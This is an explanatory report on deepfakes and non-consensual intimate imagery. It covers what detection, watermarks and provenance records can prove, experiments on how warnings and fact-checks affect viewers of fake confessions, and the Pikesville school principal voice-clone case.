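# Detecting AI fakes versus repairing the harm they do

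## Showing that something is fake and repairing the harm it does

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that people have made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. An early wave of deepfakes came in December 2017, when Reddit users ran a face-swap program to produce nude pictures of women celebrities (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). Much of the response since then has gone into telling fakes from genuine recordings. Knowing that a recording is fake is enough for some of the people depicted but changes little for others.

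An app might make a nude image from a woman's holiday photo and print "AI-generated" across one corner. A stranger who sees it would know that the body is not hers, but the face is, her colleagues can open the picture, and she cannot tell how many people have saved it. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) describe tools whose output often carries a watermark, the words "AI-generated" or a note that the picture does not show the person it appears to show. They quote one deepfake maker who thought this solved the problem, since women "can just say, 'It's not me, this has been faked'". Ding and Suresh answer that noticeably fake images still cause mental and physical harm, damage reputations and impose financial costs.

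Researchers call such a picture a non-consensual intimate image (NCII), meaning a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, that someone made or shared without consent. Making, sharing or threatening to share one is image-based sexual abuse. Usage is not settled, and *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists half a dozen competing terms. Activists object in particular to "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" implies consent.

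### What detection can establish

Authenticity detection means establishing whether an item is synthetic. Investigators have three main means of doing it: forensic classifiers, watermarks and signed origin records.

A forensic classifier is a program trained on real and synthetic examples to estimate, from the file alone, how likely a new item is to be synthetic. Early classifiers detected traces of upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small image. Several later ones have an image model rebuild the picture and measure how far the result differs from the original, because synthetic and camera images tend to rebuild differently. Classifiers are weaker on unfamiliar material. In their review of the field, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compare detectors on shared tests. One of the best, CoDA, scored 98.2% on a standard benchmark, 91.0% on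 generators new to it and 77.7% on unfamiliar subject matter. Another, DRCT, scored 89.6% overall on a test of real-world conditions but 64.3% on re-digitised images, which have been captured a second time, for example by photographing a screen.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), puts the accuracy of good proprietary detectors at roughly 95% when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool the software. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be wrong if synthetic images are rare. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on both real and synthetic images, and one image in a hundred on a site is synthetic. Out of 10,000 images, it will flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so about five flags in six are wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore treat a detector score as good enough to decide what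 a reviewer examines first, but far too weak for a public accusation.

Here, a watermark is a faint pattern that a generator writes into the pixels or sound and that a matching decoder can read later. Finding one is good evidence of which system produced the item, although attackers can forge watermarks or add them to real photographs. The absence of a watermark proves very little. Young and colleagues point out that malicious content from open-source models will not carry one, and that skilled attackers can strip existing watermarks.

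A signed origin record is attached to a file and lists who or what made the item, when, and with which edits. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The camera or AI tool writes the record and signs it with a cryptographic key, and anyone with a validator can check the signature. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis of the standard, it guarantees only that a validator can detect tampering with the record and changes to the file outside an "exclusion range" that the check skips. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a signer can put a false statement into a valid record, because the signature certifies that nobody has changed the record since signing and that it belongs to a particular key, not that its contents are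 true.

Records are also easily lost. A screenshot doesn't keep the record, and some social media sites discard it on upload. A platform could treat a missing record as suspicious, but, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) observes, that would work only if honest photographs carried records too. Jia and colleagues propose measuring this problem by durability. Among items whose mark or record a verifier could read at the start, durability is the share that remain readable after the cropping, compression and reposting usual on a given route.

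All of these methods concern an item's origin. A picture's pixels don't reveal whether the woman shown agreed to it. Jia and colleagues likewise say that detection cannot by itself establish permission, authorship or factual truth.

Detection produces a label telling viewers that an item is AI-made or altered. A platform can add one when a classifier's score passes a chosen threshold, when a decoder finds a watermark, or when a validator reads "made with AI" in an origin record. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must now mark its output in a machine-readable way, and anyone who uses these systems to publish deepfakes must label them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to compliance, includes an optional EU icon and gives the dates as 2 August 2026 for new systems, with a transition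 until 2 December 2026 for older ones. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives the aim as "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". Experiments on how well warnings protect viewers from convincing fakes have had mixed results.

### Deception and exposure

Deepfakes hurt people in two ways. Harm by deception happens because someone believes the fake. For example, a bookkeeper mistakes a cloned voice for the director's and sends money, which the bookkeeper would not have done knowing the voice was fake. Harm by exposure happens because an image is made, shared or seen, whether or not anyone believes it.

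A single fake can cause harm both by deceiving people and in ways that don't depend on deception. Suppose someone sends a synthetic nude of a teacher to her school. The head believes it is real and suspends her, and a forensic report may well get her job back. Her pupils never believed it but pass it round because it shows her face, and the report does nothing about that harm.

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults and found that labelling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make it seem less wrong to them, though the label did make other deepfakes seem substantially less wrong. The survey measured onlookers' moral judgments and not what the people depicted go through, but it undercuts the idea that a label makes a sexual fake acceptable. They conclude that American courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like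 bans on sharing real intimate images, and leave most other deepfakes to defamation law.

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a related distinction between harm to particular people and harm spread across society, such as disinformation. The two distinctions divide harms differently. A voice-clone fraud, for example, harms one victim and works entirely by deception.

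### What a remedy aims to change

A remedy is anything that stops, reduces or makes up for harm to the person depicted. Remedies differ a good deal in what they act on.

| Remedy | What it aims to change | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | What viewers believe | The image itself |
| Removal | Whether people can see the item at a given address | Copies elsewhere, and what people have already seen |
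| Blocking | Whether someone can post a known image again | New images, and sites that do not take part |
| Compensation | The victim's financial loss | Circulation |
| Punishment | The cost to the offender, and perhaps the next offender's choice | Circulation |
| Support | How the victim copes, and whether she has to act alone | Circulation, unless the helpers also pursue removal |

Removal usually follows a notice-and-removal system, which requires a platform to take an item down after a valid request. Punishment has mostly targeted individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws on intimate deepfakes from 44 American states and found that only five explicitly target technology companies or developers.

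Governments and companies can also act before anyone makes a fake image, by closing sites or restricting the tools. The usual difficulty is displacement, in which an activity moves to other sites after one closes or tightens its rules. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face.

### Competition between the two aims

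Detection and repair compete for the same attention and, to some extent, the same staff. NIST divides the life of a synthetic item into creation, publication and consumption, and says that most of the measures it discusses belong to creation and consumption. Much of the help a victim needs comes at the publication stage, where somebody has to read her report and act on it. In *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard study of how seven large platforms handle reports of NCII, Harlan, Jo and Crockett note mass layoffs in the teams that do this work. They do not attribute the layoffs to spending on detection, and the argument that detection competes with repair rests more on priorities than on any visible transfer of money.

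The law firm Stephenson Harwood, summarising the European Commission's guidelines, reports that EU law treats content as a deep fake if it looks like a real person, place, event, organisation or thing and "would falsely appear" authentic. Covington, another law firm, reads the draft guidelines as making intent to deceive irrelevant. Under such a rule, someone who posts a synthetic nude with a clear label could meet the labelling duty while the image keeps circulating.

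Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Labelling the images as AI-generated does not exempt a system from the ban. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives maximum fines of 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking the ban, compared with 15 million euros or 3% for failing to mark AI output. The word "realistic" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers crude fakes, which Ding and Suresh also regard as harmful. The ban applies to AI systems, so it does not remove pictures that are already online.

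When a remedy depends on an item being fake, somebody has to prove that it is. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) warns that victims may have to do this while also pursuing takedowns and dealing with reposts. Rules that cover both real and synthetic images, such as the US Take It Down Act, remove the need for that proof. Some reporting forms still don't account for fakes. Harlan and colleagues found that Snapchat offers the category "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which presumes that the nudes were real and in the victim's possession.

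Still, detecting a fake can help repair the harm it does. A victim can use proof that a recording is synthetic to win back a job or support a defamation claim. A watermark or a detector may indicate which model produced an image, and so which company should be held responsible. Ding and Suresh criticize relying on transparency but accept that it may help with accountability and content moderation. Proof can also be used against a victim. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone feeds a real image into a generator to get a near-identical synthetic copy, then uses the correct finding that the copy is synthetic to cast doubt on the original.

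### Detecting a fake and finding its copies

Deciding whether an image is synthetic and finding where a known image has appeared are separate tasks, though people often call both detection. The second relies on hash matching, in which software computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of an image and a platform compares it with the hashes of new uploads. A "hard" hash matches only identical files, while a "soft" hash also matches copies with small edits but occasionally produces false matches, so Young and colleagues recommend manual review of its matches.

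A fingerprint match shows that two files contain the same or nearly the same picture. It does not show whether AI made the picture, but a victim does not need to know that to have copies blocked. A classifier can judge with high confidence whether AI made a particular file, but it does not locate other copies. Neither method helps someone who suspects that an image exists but has never found it, because she has no file to fingerprint or test.

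### Judging whether a remedy worked

The evidence for a remedy covers a series of steps: whether the person depicted requested removal, whether the platform removed the item, how long it was online, how many people viewed it, and whether the same picture or a new version reappeared. The last step is the effect on the victim's wellbeing, which is the purpose of the remedy.

Most published figures cover the first step, reporting. Among the platforms that Harlan and colleagues examined, only X and Reddit report non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) separately. X counted 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024. Reddit counted 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. The number of reports differs from the number of victims, partly because people report repeatedly. In a 2022 study by the British domestic abuse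 charity Refuge, 41% of those reporting such abuse had reported content more than three times in the hope of a reply. Victims who never learn of an image make no report. Reddit's 49.7% figure also doesn't show whether the remaining reports were mistaken or came from victims it turned away.

A post can look removed when it is not. TikTok and X state that a reported post will disappear from the reporter's own feed, but others can still see it while it awaits review. Legal deadlines for removal, such as the 48-hour one in the US, start from the request, so an image removed on time may still have been up for a month before the woman in it found out. Views matter as well as time, but a removal rate counts a post that twelve people saw the same as one that 200,000 people saw.

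Tracking whether images reappear is harder. A perpetrator who notices a takedown can generate new variants from the same source photograph, and most of the platforms do not tell victims whether anyone has uploaded the image again. A remedy could therefore score well on requests, removals and speed while the victim faces new images every week.

Even a conviction may not repair the harm to victims. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes victims of deepfake bots on the messaging service Telegram who had no way of knowing whether the bots had stored their pictures, reused them or added them to training data. Punishing the perpetrator did not remove that fear. Finding out how victims fare requires asking them. When Refuge did so, 95% of its interview participants were dissatisfied with how platforms had responded, but this doesn't show how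 many of them recovered.

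## Fake confession videos with warnings: what experiments found

A label on a fake video helps the person shown only if viewers who read the label stop holding the video against them. Psychologists have tested this by showing people a fake confession or accusation, telling some of them that the footage is fake, and asking what they think of the accused. The warnings reduce the damage, but in most of these experiments a good part of it remains, even among viewers who accept that the video is fake. Fact-checks, which explain what is wrong with a claim, repaired a politician's reputation in one large study but not in another.

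### Spotting fakes unaided

Without help, viewers mostly miss a well-made deepfake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed about 1,100 people in the UK five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw five genuine clips, and another saw four genuine clips and a deepfake by a visual-effects artist. When asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes. A third group learned in advance that at least one clip was fake, but only 21.6% of them picked out the deepfake and nothing else, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one clip at random.

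The result depended partly on the quality of one video, and viewers did better than chance in other experiments from that period. Generators have improved since then. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched real and fake clips while researchers recorded their answers, brain signals and eye movements. None of these measures reliably separated the real clips from the fake ones. The footage showed only heads and shoulders, so a wider scene might have given viewers more clues.

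If viewers cannot recognise a deepfake, someone has to warn them. The EU requires deepfakes to be labelled, on the assumption that people will then disregard the content.

### Two fake confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested that assumption in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Earlier studies had mostly compared warned and unwarned viewers of the same fake. That comparison can show that a warning helps, but not how much the fake still influences warned viewers, because both groups have heard its message. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore added a control group that never heard it.

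The first two experiments used a 60-second clip in which John Carter, an invented local government official, admits taking a bribe, apparently unaware that he is being filmed in a bar. An actor played Carter in the genuine version. For the fake, the researchers swapped in another actor's face using the program DeepFaceLab. The control group watched the genuine version with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words.

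Some participants first read a generic warning that asked them to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Others read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Both warnings came with a short explanation of the term "deepfake". Afterwards, everyone answered the question "Do you think John Carter is guilty of a crime?" on a seven-point scale. The lowest rating, −3, meant "definitely not", and the highest, +3, meant "definitely yes". Someone with no evidence either way could sensibly choose 0, which stood for "impossible to say".

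The first experiment compared only the control group with people who saw the fake after the specific warning. The control group averaged −0.40 and the warned group 0.87, close to "maybe yes". Of the warned viewers, 53% thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the control group. Warned viewers also rated him less suitable for public office.

The second experiment had seven groups and allows a calculation of how much a warning removes.

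| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Rise above control |
|---|---|---|
| Control, confession obscured | −0.29 | none |
| Fake video, no warning | 2.14 | 2.43 |
| Fake video, generic warning | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Fake video, specific warning | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 2.47 |
| Real video, generic warning | 1.49 | 1.78 |
| Real video, specific warning | 1.29 | 1.58 |

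Without a warning, the fake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points, almost as much as the real confession. With the specific warning, it still raised the rating by 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the fake's effect. That percentage is rough because the groups had between 34 and 48 members. The warned group and the control group differed by 0.60 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.05, so the remaining effect could be slight or very large.

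In their third experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky changed the speaker's sex and age, the offence and the technology used to make the fake. An invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, tells her followers that someone saw her eating meat. Generative AI produced the fake from a single three-minute recording of the actor telling an unrelated story. Participants said whether they believed that Palmer had eaten a burger. Those who saw the real video without a warning averaged 2.00, and those who saw the fake after a specific warning averaged 1.04. The share who believed in her guilt because of the video was 87.5% among unwarned viewers of the fake and 56% among warned ones. This experiment had no control group, so it has no figure comparable to the 37%, but its results point in the same direction as the earlier ones.

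### Viewers who believed the warning

A warning might fail because people do not believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky checked this by looking separately at viewers who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said so. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole warned group, so accepting that the confession was fake made no visible difference to how guilty they thought Carter was. In the second experiment, the 47 people who accepted either kind of warning averaged 0.43, still above the control group's −0.29, and 45% of them thought Carter guilty because of the video. The 30 who accepted the warning about Palmer averaged 0.67, and half of them relied on her confession.

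This evidence is weaker than the main comparison. Participants' own answers determined who was in the group, so random assignment no longer guarantees that they resemble the control group. The coding also combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely", so some of the believers may have had doubts. Most of them explained their belief by pointing to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign of limited trust in warnings, at least in one that seemed to come from a social media platform.

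Clark and Lewandowsky also raise a doubt about their whole design. Carter is an invented man in an invented scandal, and the video of him is fake within that story. Participants had to distinguish the story from the fake video inside it to see that the confession was not evidence of his guilt. Someone who judged Carter like a film character, by what happens on screen, could call him guilty without holding any false belief about the world. The participants' written explanations showed no confusion of this kind, but Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule it out. Their conclusion that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting such videos, as well as labelling them, depends partly on how serious this problem is.

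### Discrediting the speaker

People generally believe a claim less when they distrust its source, so a warning might work better alongside a reason to distrust the speaker. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which reports two experiments with 1,250 UK participants each. Everyone read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a supposed witness names a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. Whittaker does not appear in the clip. Some viewers first read a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely to be false. A control group read only the briefing.

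In the first experiment, the same synthetic woman spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners often trust foreign-accented speakers less. The warning lowered guilt ratings considerably, with a partial eta squared of 0.126, meaning that it accounted for roughly an eighth of the variation in ratings once the accent was set aside. The accent had a small effect (0.010) in the opposite direction to the one predicted, as viewers thought Whittaker guiltier when the witness had an Indian accent. Spearing and colleagues suspect that UK listeners notice the flaws of a synthetic voice more easily in an accent they know.

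The second experiment discredited the witness openly. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered guilt ratings more than the warning did (0.103 against 0.060), but it did not make the warning more effective. The warning had a clear effect on viewers who were told she was a doctor (0.064) and a slight one on those who were told she was a fraudster (0.010). Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions only halved the effect the clip had on viewers who were told she was a respected doctor and got no warning.

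A likely reason is that both measures affect how much viewers trust what the witness says. The fraud convictions had already lowered that trust, so the warning could not lower it as much. Warned viewers also found the voiceover less reliable when it praised the witness than when it attacked her, so the warning may have worked partly by leading viewers to discount the praise.

Discrediting the speaker would be a poor way to help anyone outside the laboratory. The woman shown in a fake video never made the confession, and Spearing and colleagues warn that attacking her character could do her unjustified harm. They present the result as evidence about how people process warnings and do not recommend the method.

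### Why a withdrawn claim keeps its influence

Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for cases where a claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after a clear and credible correction. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes a classic demonstration by Johnson and Seifert. Participants read a news report that blamed a warehouse fire on carelessly stored volatile materials, and later read that this was wrong. They acknowledged the correction but still relied on the original claim when answering questions about the fire.

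One explanation is that people store both the claim and its correction in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort, so they sometimes recall only the claim. Another is that people build a mental model of an event, and a correction that removes part of it, such as the cause of a fire, leaves a gap. People may prefer a complete model with a false part to a true one with a gap, which would explain why a correction works better when it supplies a replacement, such as arson. This explanation also fits the hit-and-run experiments, which offered no other driver in place of Whittaker.

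Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the two explanations against each other. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had closed because a company dumped toxic chemicals, and then read a retraction. Either statement could come from a credible journalist or from a blogger with low credibility. Some participants learned who was speaking before each statement, and others only afterwards, but before making their final judgments. Learning the sources afterwards had no effect, although it should have helped if the problem were recalling the right statement at the end. When participants knew the sources from the start, credibility mattered, largely through their understanding of the event, which Hey and colleagues measured after each statement. The result favours the mental-model explanation, although some of the effects they found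 did not follow from it.

That experiment also suggests that a warning should come before the video, while viewers are still forming their picture of events. Clark and Lewandowsky put their warning first, but the confession still kept a third of its effect. The usual mental-model account, in which people fail to revise a story they have already built, does not fit those viewers very well, because they knew about the fake before they had a story to revise.

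Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020) offer a rival account, in which the continued influence is not an error. In *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, they treat the claim and its retraction as contradictory testimony from two imperfectly reliable sources. Suppose a viewer thinks that one official in ten takes bribes, that a genuine confession would prove guilt, and that a deepfake warning has a one in five chance of being wrong. She should then put the probability that Carter is guilty at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, almost three times her initial 10%. Many of the 101 participants in their experiment accepted the assumptions behind this reasoning, though very few could do the full calculation. The account can explain why a fake video still influences viewers who only half trust the warning, but it has more difficulty explaining any influence on viewers who are sure the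 video is fake.

Retractions seem to work better for claims about a person's character than for claims about the cause of an event. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave participants 27 short statements about a man called John. One was damning, for example that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some participants later read a retraction. In one of three experiments the retracted statement still lowered their opinion of John, and in the other two they discounted it completely. Earlier studies that Mickelberg and colleagues review suggest an exception for claims that match what people already believe. A withdrawn allegation that a politician took a felon's money kept hurting the politician among supporters of the other party, and a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression kept affecting how people saw a patient. The effect of a fake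 is probably hardest to undo when the fake fits an existing prejudice.

### Fact-checks, labels and the passage of time

Corrections worked better in experiments that gave viewers different information and asked them different questions. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports on a study of 2,085 people and fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos worsened attitudes, emotions and voting intentions towards the politician, whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing, but text-only fakes did not. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

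Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam got a less encouraging result with fake videos of two well-known politicians. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that they recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and questioned them three times within a week in 2021. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed the Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma giving an anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found both much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. A point-by-point fact-check straight after the video lowered belief further but did not restore either politician's reputation. General advice on spotting false news, which some participants read beforehand,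 had almost no effect.

The damage in that study did not depend much on belief. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, also lists an experiment in which a deepfake lowered opinions of a politician although viewers did not rate it credible. A fact-check corrects beliefs, so it can do little when viewers never believed the video but still came to dislike the politician more. This may explain why Dan's result was different, though that is a guess from comparing two separate studies. A corruption video can do damage by convincing people, and a fact-check can undo that, but most viewers already believed that Pelosi had not praised the rioters.

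Time reduced the ill feeling towards Pelosi and Buma more than the fact-check did, and most of it had gone by the end of the week. Clark and Lewandowsky, and Spearing and colleagues, took their ratings within minutes of the video. The 37% that remained after the warning might have shrunk in a few days, or grown if people remembered the confession and forgot the warning.

The lighter remedy, and the one platforms mostly use, is a short label. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in all, using misleading AI-generated images that had circulated online. Some labels described how the image was made ("generated using artificial intelligence"), and others warned of possible harm ("could mislead people"). Participants judged the post's claim after an unrelated task that distracted them from the label. Every type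 of label reduced belief in the claim, on average by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. In the first, the plain AI label reduced belief by 0.14 and a label reading "Manipulated" by 0.27. Combining the AI wording with the warning about misleading people produced the largest drop, 0.34. The plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

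| Experiments | What viewers learned | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Lewandowsky | One-line warning before the video | Guilt of an invented official, minutes later | About 37% of the effect remained |
| Spearing and colleagues | Warning before the video, plus a bad reference for the witness | Guilt of an invented politician, minutes later | About half the effect remained |
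| Dan | Journalistic fact-check | Attitudes, emotions and voting intentions | Damage much reduced or gone |
| Hameleers and colleagues, as Petrova reports | Point-by-point fact-check after the video | Belief and opinion of a known politician, over a week | Belief fell, and opinion recovered mainly with time |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Short label under an image | Belief in a claim, and intention to share | Belief fell slightly, and the AI label barely changed sharing |

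This table could support almost any answer to whether labels "work", depending on the outcome measured. Nearly every correction reduces belief in a specific claim. Corrections change opinions of a person less reliably, and explanations change them more than tags do. The sharing result matters separately for a victim, because every share brings the video to people who may never see a correction.

### Doubting genuine videos

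Warnings also make people doubt real videos. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants watched the genuine confession after a false warning that it was a deepfake. The warning lowered Carter's guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, removing more than a third of the effect of true evidence. The generic warning lowered it to 1.49, although it did not make viewers more likely to call the video a deepfake. It seems to have made them trust video in general a little less, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using generic warnings. With the burger video, the false warning made a smaller difference (2.00 against 1.56) that could easily be chance.

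Other experiments had similar results. When Lewis and colleagues told people that at least one of five clips was fake, nearly half marked more than one. Hameleers and Marquart found that calling an authentic political video misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility, and the effect lasted three days. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, report that people often mistake a real scandal video for a deepfake when it shows a politician from their own party. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno use the term "liar's dividend" for the support a politician can keep after a scandal by falsely dismissing the story as fake.

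Wittenberg and colleagues warn that if platforms label only some AI images, viewers may assume the unlabelled ones are authentic. That could further harm a person depicted in a fake that the detector misses. General doubt about videos is also a problem for victims, because a person who answers a fake with a genuine video of herself needs her audience to believe it.

### What ratings of strangers leave out

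John Carter, Amelia Palmer and Christian Whittaker are fictional, and the ratings had no consequences for anyone. A real victim's employer must decide whether to keep her, or her neighbours whether to speak to her, and the experiments don't show what rating on a seven-point scale would lead them to fire or shun her. People who know the victim have other evidence about her character, which might protect her. The Dutch and American experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the politicians' own supporters turned against them most sharply.

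Conditions in the experiments also favoured the warnings. Spearing and colleagues showed their warnings alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Wittenberg and colleagues placed small banners under images, and some participants admitted that they had missed them at first. More people would miss such banners on a busy social media feed, and copies of a video often circulate without the label.

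Most participants saw a fake only once. Pelosi's reputation suffered more among Americans who saw her video twice, and it recovered within a week in an experiment where nobody was reposting the clip. Outside an experiment, a fake can reappear whenever someone searches for the victim's name.

The experiments measured viewers' responses, and the researchers did not ask the people in the videos how they were affected. Clark and Lewandowsky could not have learned much by asking, because the people in their videos were actors who had agreed to take part.

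## A school principal and a company payment: what proof of a fake can repair

Unlike the invented officials in those experiments, Eric Eiswert was a real school principal in Maryland. His employer removed him from his school as soon as a fake recording of him began to spread in January 2024. In the same month, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid HK$200 million to criminals after a video call with fake colleagues. Both fakes did harm because people believed them, so proof of fakery had about the best chance it ever has of helping.

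### The Pikesville recording

Eiswert ran Pikesville High School, in a suburb of Baltimore with large Black and Jewish populations. In December 2023 he began looking into a $1,916 payment that his athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had arranged for a coach who was Darien's roommate. He also told Darien that the school might not renew his contract.

*‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports how prosecutors later described the forgery in court. Darien bought a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded a recording of his private conversation with Eiswert. In the resulting clip, a voice like Eiswert's insulted Black students and Jewish residents, with background noise added for realism. The clip was sent to colleagues from an email account that police linked to Darien. One teacher told police she had forwarded it to a student who she knew would spread it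 quickly, according to The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper.

The clip was convincing partly because it named members of staff and used school jargon. In the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*, Baltimore resident Alfie Malone says he compared the clip with genuine recordings of Eiswert, thought the voices matched, and shared it. One version had nearly two million views within hours.

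| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | The clip spreads. Police interview Eiswert, who calls it an AI fake and names Darien as the likely maker. The school system removes Eiswert from the school. |
| Within 48 hours | Eiswert's union, by its own account, gives the school system a forensic analysis. |
| March 2024 | Outside experts tell a newspaper that the evidence of AI is overwhelming, though they cannot be 100% sure. |
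| 25 April 2024 | Police announce "conclusive evidence" that the recording is not authentic and arrest Darien. |
| January 2025 | Eiswert sues Darien, the school system and several employees. |
| 28 April 2025 | Darien is convicted of disturbing school operations and gets four months in jail. |
| Late 2025 | Eiswert's lawsuit ends in a settlement on undisclosed terms. |
| June 2026 | The school's former assistant principal files her own lawsuit. |

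In the 99 days between the first posts and the police announcement, Eiswert and his family received threats, and police guarded his home. School staff also felt unsafe. Some teachers believed someone had secretly recorded the principal and feared hidden microphones, and one person took sensitive phone calls in a parked car.

A lack of forensic evidence does not explain most of the delay. The union says it delivered its expert's analysis within two days, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*. The lawsuit, as quoted by K-12 Dive, says the analysis found that the clip was deceptively compiled and "possibly entirely fabricated using AI tools". Eiswert also passed a polygraph test, according to Law&Crime's *'Refused to correct the record'*. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, would say publicly only that she could not confirm the recording was genuine.

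Rogers had some reason to be cautious, because the analysis came from the union that represented Eiswert, its wording was hedged, and a police inquiry was under way. But she had also called the remarks "highly offensive", which most people would have heard as a comment on Eiswert. The school system could have added, without taking a side, that an expert disputed the recording. It has declined to discuss the case, and because of the settlement, no court ruled on how it behaved.

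The public was no easier to persuade. When the union said the clip was AI-generated, many Banner readers thought the claim was an excuse, and the backlash grew.

Police consulted two academic specialists. Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI-generated content that a person had edited afterwards. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that someone had manipulated the recording and spliced several recordings together. Their accounts of how the clip was made differ, but either is good reason not to treat it as a record of something Eiswert said, which was all his employer needed to know. Detectives identified the maker through ordinary police work, using an email account, the school's network records, and a phone that took them nine months to unlock.

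### What the finding gave back to Eiswert

The police announcement officially cleared Eiswert and shifted the blame to Darien. It probably helped Eiswert in the lawsuit, although what he received in the settlement is not public. He is a principal again, but at Sparrows Point Middle School instead of Pikesville, where the school system kept temporary administrators for the rest of the school year. His lawyers described the move as a further breach of his contract.

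At Darien's sentencing, more than a year after the clip appeared, Eiswert said that he was "slowly rebuilding" his career and beginning to heal. Darien had entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that prosecutors could prove the case but does not admit guilt. So the conviction came without a confession that Eiswert could show to doubters. The judge, Jan Marshall Alexander, said it was clear that Eiswert had not made the remarks, and also that a good part of the community would always see him differently. (In November 2026 a federal court sentenced Darien to 20 years for sexually exploiting boys, as WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026) reports. That case has nothing to do with the recording.)

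The judge's prediction fits what the BBC's reporter had found in Pikesville some months after the announcement. Sharon, who lived opposite the school, talked for several minutes as though the clip were real. When her husband reminded her that it was fake, she agreed that she had learned this, but said she was still angry. Malone had spoken that same day to a friend who had never heard that the clip was AI. Sharon's case is a different failure, because she had accepted the correction and kept the feeling anyway, much as warned viewers did in the laboratory. A few interviews can't establish how common either reaction was.

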